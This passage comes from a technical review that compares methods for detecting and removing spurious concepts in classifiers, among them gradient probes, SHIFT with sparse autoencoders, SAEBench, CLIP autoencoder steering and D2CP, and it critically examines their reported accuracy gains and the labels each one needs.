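5. Let $m_k$ be the share of misses in which the step switches concept $k$ on, minus the share in which it switches it off. Let $f_k$ be the share of false alarms in which the step switches it off, minus the share in which it switches it on. The concept's score is

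$$S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(m_k + f_k) .$$

A concept counts as spurious if its score is above 0.55. Vitry and colleagues checked this cut-off on two datasets with a known spurious attribute. On Waterbirds, they used masks that separate bird from background, and the patches that best matched the high-scoring concepts were more than 80% background on average. They then reused the Waterbirds settings on CelebA, so CelebA is the better test of how the method works when the spurious attribute is unknown.

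#### What the score measures

With two classes and a linear final layer, the gradient has a simple form. Let $w_y$ and $w_o$ be the final layer's weights for the class under study and the other class, and let $p$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class. For a miss, the step is

$$a' = a + d\,p\,(w_y - w_o),$$

and for a false alarm it goes in exactly the opposite direction. Every miss therefore moves the same way, and only the distance varies. Vitry and colleagues set $d$ to 20,000, and $p$ is above 0.5 for any misclassified image, so the step is at least 10,000 times the difference in weights. After a step that large, the activations probably depend much more on the classifier's weights than on the image.

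In the extreme case, a concept that the classifier uses as evidence for the class is active after the step in every miss and inactive in every false alarm. The score then depends only on how often the concept was active before the step:

$$S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(1 + P(\text{active} \mid \text{false alarm}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{miss})\big) .$$

This fits the finding that larger steps made the score more reliable up to a point and then made no further difference. If water appears in 90% of the false alarms for "waterbird" and 10% of the misses, it scores 0.9. Webbed feet would score 0.1 if they appeared in 10% of the false alarms and 90% of the misses.

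But a concept that is equally common in both kinds of error scores 0.5, just below the cut-off of 0.55. A difference of 10 percentage points is enough to reach the cut-off, so the method is likely to flag some concepts that aren't spurious. That seems to have happened when Vitry and colleagues trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, without the usual correlation between digit and colour. At this cut-off, the method flagged an average of 1.4 or 2.1 concepts per network, depending on the held-out set, although they report that it doesn't find a bias where there is none. Suppressing the flagged concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%.

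A concept can also score high when ambiguous evidence, rather than misleading evidence, causes the errors. One concept flagged for "not blond" on CelebA consisted entirely of dark hair, which nearly defines the class. Photos of people with dark blond hair may cause false alarms by activating the concept, and photos of people with light brown hair may cause misses by not activating it. Dark hair would then get a high score even though it isn't spurious.

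#### Suppressing the flagged concepts

To correct a prediction, Vitry and colleagues subtract the flagged concepts from the image's activations, rescale the result to the activations' original length and pass it to the final layer. As a control, they suppress the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The table gives accuracy (%) averaged over ten training runs.

| Dataset | Measure | Unedited | Flagged concepts suppressed | Random concepts suppressed |
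|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 45.9 | 63.8 | 43.7 |
| Waterbirds | Average | 82.1 | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| CelebA | Worst group | 43.4 | 53.8 | 45.4 |
| CelebA | Average | 95.3 | 94.9 | 94.1 |

The 17.9-point gain on Waterbirds is good evidence that the method found the background. An open-vocabulary image classifier labelled the patches of the common landbird concept with words such as "bamboo", and those of the waterbird concept with "wave" and "sea". Methods that retrain a network with group labels do much better, with worst-group accuracies of 87% to 93% on Waterbirds and 81% to 89% on CelebA.

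The 10.4-point gain on CelebA is harder to interpret. Results from random suppression varied widely there, with a reported spread of 17.9 points. The paper reports its spreads as standard errors, but this one is too large to be a standard error over ten runs, so they are probably standard deviations. Suppressing the flagged concepts beat suppressing random ones by 8.4 points. If the spreads are standard deviations, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

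The flagged concepts also correlate only weakly with the gender annotation, averaging 0.16, compared with 0.12 for other pairs of concept and attribute. On Waterbirds, the flagged concepts' average correlation with the background was 0.39, compared with 0.15 for other pairs. Vitry and colleagues explain that gender is spread over the whole face, while a patch shows only lips, an eye or a hairline. They argue that such details carry partial information about gender, so suppressing them still helps.

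A general shift in predictions toward "blond" could also explain the gain. Five of the six CelebA concepts that the paper illustrates count as evidence for "not blond". Suppressing them makes "blond" more likely for many images, which would improve accuracy on blond men whether or not the concepts are related to gender.

On the skewed version of Colored MNIST, suppression lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 30.4%, 23.0% or 15.0%, depending on the held-out set, although random suppression did even worse. Vitry and colleagues suspect that the concepts mix colour with digit shape. The method also never found a concept for the digit nine, whose usual colour was grey, in ten runs. They suggest that the network treats grey as a default. If so, the network represents grey as the absence of other colours, and a method that breaks activations into concepts that are present can't isolate it.

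### Sparse autoencoders and SHIFT

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few learned features from a large collection. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

$$c = h(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = \sum_i c_i f_i + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The encoder turns the activations $a$ into coefficients $c$, and $h$ sets most of these coefficients to zero. The vectors $f_i$ are the features, and they outnumber the dimensions of $a$. Training needs no labels and makes $\hat{a}$ close to $a$ while keeping few coefficients active.

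Setting a feature's coefficient to zero removes the feature. Unlike RoboShot's removal, this changes only the inputs in which the feature is active. For example, removing a feature for water would not change the activations of a photograph without water.

SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a method by Marks and colleagues (2024), uses these features to correct a trained classifier. A person or a language model looks at the features that influence the classifier, judges which are irrelevant to the task and removes them. Training the classifier requires class labels, but nobody has to label the spurious attribute or think of it in advance. The judge only has to recognise it, which is easier. For example, someone who would never have listed "text ends in a full stop" as a risk can still see immediately that it shouldn't decide who wrote the text.

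The judge can only assess features that the autoencoder has learned, and these vary between training runs. Gadgil and colleagues matched each feature with the most similar one from other runs. For large autoencoders on three language models, the average cosine similarity was only 0.20 to 0.37. An audit with one autoencoder could therefore miss a spurious concept that a second would have shown. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) report that about 20% of the features in a standard autoencoder with 4,096 features never activate. They reduced this share almost to zero, and made features more consistent between runs, by forcing the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder vectors to equal one.

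#### A language model as the judge

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried a procedure much like SHIFT. They trained simple classifiers, each on eight autoencoder features, and tested them on data that differed from the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described each feature from examples. OpenAI's o1 then ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task, and the researchers removed the lowest-ranked features.

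Keeping only the top feature raised the area under the ROC curve (AUC) on the new data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. In a third task, the paper reports that pruning raised the AUC by 0.077, but it also concludes that this task needs all eight features, so the AUC probably fell. o1's prompt described how the new data would differ, which made its job easier than in a real audit.

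Spurious features explained little of the drop in performance on new data. In the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the best feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 after translation into French. It represented the right concept but responded to it mainly in English, so removing other features can't fix its poor performance in French.

The descriptions can also mislead the judge. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A judge who relied on that description would have removed the most useful feature for the task.

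#### The SAEBench test

Human judgement is slow and hard to standardise, so SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders by Karvonen and colleagues (2025), includes an automatic version of SHIFT. As Gadgil and colleagues describe it, the test uses short biographies labelled with profession and gender. A linear classifier learns to tell, for example, professors from nurses on a skewed set in which the professors are men and the nurses are women. The test then removes the 20 features that contribute most to a second classifier, one trained to predict gender. After retraining the profession classifier without them, it measures accuracy on a balanced set:

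$$S_{\text{SHIFT}} = \frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{skewed}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{skewed}}} .$$

Here $A_{\text{skewed}}$ is the original classifier's accuracy, $A_{\text{removed}}$ is its accuracy after removal, and $A_{\text{balanced}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. A score of 1 means removal does as well as balancing the data, and 0 means removal has no effect.

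SHIFT avoids gender labels, but the test uses them in its most important step, choosing which features to remove. The test therefore measures whether an autoencoder keeps a known concept separate from the task, not whether anyone could have discovered that concept.

Even with this help, the scores were low. Gadgil and colleagues tested a small language model, Pythia-70M, on four pairs of professions. Scores ranged from 0.003 to 0.066, so removal closed less than 7% of the gap at best. This may be partly because gender is spread over many features. On all four pairs, combining eight autoencoders trained from different starting weights gave lower scores than using one large autoencoder. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that some gender features remained after removal because the combination contained more than 20 similar ones. Scores were highest when each new autoencoder was trained to reconstruct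 what the earlier ones had missed, which leaves fewer duplicates.

One good feature is enough to find a concept, but removing the concept requires identifying every feature that carries it. Users of SHIFT face the same problem, because the judge has to recognise all of those features.

### Sparse autoencoders on CLIP

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the 12 layers of CLIP ViT-B/32's image encoder. Each autoencoder had 49,152 features for 768 dimensions. Their classifiers are zero-shot, like RoboShot's, but they choose the features to remove with the spurious attribute already known. They divide the training images by the attribute, such as a water or land background, and select every feature whose average activation is higher by at least $\tau$ when the attribute is present:

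$$\mathbb{E}\big[f_j(x) \mid \text{present}\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[f_j(x) \mid \text{absent}\big] + \tau .$$

Joseph and colleagues choose $\tau$ on validation images by overall and worst-group accuracy, so the method needs attribute labels in training and both class and attribute labels in validation. A strict version selects for the best result on both measures. A relaxed version prioritizes the worst group and allows accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to 4%. For CelebA, they reverse the usual task, so the classifier predicts gender and blond hair is the spurious attribute. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) for the best layer.

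| Dataset | Unedited | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 22.4 | 24.6 | 36.6 |
| CelebA, predicting gender | 77.8 | 81.1 | 86.7 |

The strict gains are small. The CelebA scores are all consistent with a worst group of 180 images, which would make the gain of 3.3 points six images. The Waterbirds gain is 14 images out of 642. These are also the best results from 12 layers and several kinds of autoencoder, apparently chosen by their test scores, so they are higher than a user could expect. The paper's summary table pairs the 24.6% on Waterbirds with an average accuracy of 71.95%, but in the full results those figures come from different autoencoders.

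The relaxed gains, 91 images on Waterbirds and 16 on CelebA, are more convincing, and average accuracy rose slightly on both. Removing random features changed almost nothing, so the selected features did matter. Still, RoboShot raised the same model's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 26.5 points without labels, against 14.2 here. The class texts may differ, but access to 49,152 features and the true backgrounds gave no obvious advantage.

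Many features may have little effect on the output. Joseph and colleagues set individual features to a high value and measured how CLIP's scores for 5,000 words changed. In the last layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 features they tested had a strong, specific effect. Some of the rest may act only in combination or represent concepts missing from the word list.

The autoencoders were more useful against a different shortcut. CLIP may classify an object as a tiger if someone writes "tiger" on the photograph. To find the responsible features, Joseph and colleagues compared ordinary images with copies that had words added. This method requires knowing about the shortcut but doesn't need attribute annotations. Removing 495 features raised accuracy on three test sets from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67% and 54% to 79%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points.

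### Do simple baselines find the same thing?

Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on a language model's activations for 113 tasks. Adding classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to the available methods did not consistently improve performance. The features still seemed useful for noticing spurious correlations, because a person can examine them one by one.

One task was to distinguish human text from text written by ChatGPT. A single feature reached an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation. Because of a flaw in the dataset, the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Few people would have thought of this when asked how human and AI writing differ.

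But Kantamneni and colleagues then found the same flaw without an autoencoder. They trained an ordinary logistic regression on the activations, applied it to 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and found that it responded most to punctuation. They also used both approaches to find wrong labels in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

This weakens the case for autoencoders as a discovery tool, though the evidence comes from a few examples. Logistic regression gives one direction per task, so its strongest responses show the dominant shortcut. If a classifier relies on several shortcuts, an autoencoder can list them separately, and a person can remove one and keep the others. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but didn't test it on a dataset with several known shortcuts.

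### D2CP: concepts from a diffusion model

A decomposition doesn't have to come from the classifier under study. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, train a diffusion model, which learns to reconstruct images from noise. An encoder breaks each image into concept vectors that guide the reconstruction. Their method, D2CP, then trains a linear classifier on these vectors with class labels. It selects the images that this classifier gets right most confidently, averages each concept's vectors within each class, and scores concept $k$ for class $c$ by its influence on the decision:

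$$r_{c,k} = \big|\, \bar{e}_{c,k}^\top (w_{1,k} - w_{0,k}) \,\big| ,$$

where $\bar{e}_{c,k}$ is the average vector and $w_{1,k}$ and $w_{0,k}$ are the classifier's weights for that concept. The concepts with the highest scores in both classes count as spurious. D2CP uses them to guess the spurious attribute of every training image, then trains prompt vectors for a frozen image model with group DRO on the guessed groups.

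The score measures how much a concept influences the classifier, but it doesn't distinguish spurious concepts from useful ones. Zhao and colleagues assume that a classifier trained on skewed data relies more on spurious cues because they are easier to learn. On CelebA, however, hair colour should influence a hair-colour classifier at least as much as gender does. If D2CP selected hair colour, its later steps would treat evidence for the class as something to remove.

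On the benchmarks, the assumption held well enough. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the mined CelebA concept with that of another image, the diffusion model generated a face closer to the other gender and left most other details unchanged. They also trained their final classifier with different attribute labels, with these worst-group accuracies (%):

| Attribute labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
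|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.3 | 68.5 | 0.0 |
| From the mined concepts | 83.3 | 88.7 | 88.4 |
| True | 90.4 | 89.8 | 92.8 |

The mined labels gave most of the benefit of true labels, especially on CelebA. They were least accurate in one CelebA group, probably blond men, where only 50.3% of the training images got the right label. The full method scored higher than the middle row, with 90.8% on Waterbirds and 91.8% on CelebA, but it also uses groups guessed by XRM, an earlier technique that doesn't decompose images into concepts.

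D2CP needs the class label of every training image. Zhao and colleagues list it as using no group information, but they choose the final model by its worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires group labels for those images.

### What activations reveal and what a task description adds

The methods differ mainly in how they decide that a concept is spurious, which also determines the labels they need.

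| Method | Source of the concepts | How it picks the spurious ones | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboShot | Language model | Wording of the question | None |
| Gradient probe (Vitry and colleagues) | Factorised activations | Pattern of errors | Class, on held-out images |
| SHIFT | Sparse autoencoder | Person or language model | Class, to train the classifier |
| SAEBench test | Sparse autoencoder | Classifier for the known attribute | Class and attribute |
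| Joseph and colleagues | Sparse autoencoder | Comparison of images with and without the attribute | Attribute in training, class and attribute in validation |
| D2CP | Diffusion model | Influence on a classifier | Class in training, class and group in validation |

Activations can reveal concepts that have no obvious link to the task, such as the punctuation in the AI texts. Vitry and colleagues also found that one of the concepts supporting "not blond" was for the colour and darkness of the background. Its correlation with being a man was 0.32, well above the average for flagged concepts. A language model asked how blond and dark-haired people differ might mention gender or make-up but is unlikely to mention a dark background. It also wouldn't mention writing on the photograph if asked about tigers and house cats.

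A task description also needs no images, so someone can use it before collecting any data. The gradient probe needs enough misclassified examples, and Vitry and colleagues note that a classifier with few errors may require deliberately difficult tests. The held-out images must also contain the spurious attribute. If none of them shows a bird over water, decomposing them will not produce a concept for water, but a language model can still name it from the task description.

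Language models can also name broad concepts that a decomposition splits up. In the CelebA activations, for example, gender appeared as lips, eyebrows, hairlines and other fragments, none of which closely matched the annotation. A concept from a language model also already has a name, while one found in activations has to be interpreted, and the interpretation can be wrong, as it was for the Italian feature.

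Either source still requires a judgement about whether a concept is spurious. In SHIFT, this judgement comes after the decomposition, so it covers only concepts that the model has learned. UNMASK starts with a language model's judgement and then tests the classifier.

CLIP ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds would be a good setting for comparing the two sources of concepts directly, because Adila and colleagues have a language model's list for this task and Joseph and colleagues have trained autoencoders on this model. Applying the same edit to both sets of concepts would separate the quality of the concepts from the quality of the edit.
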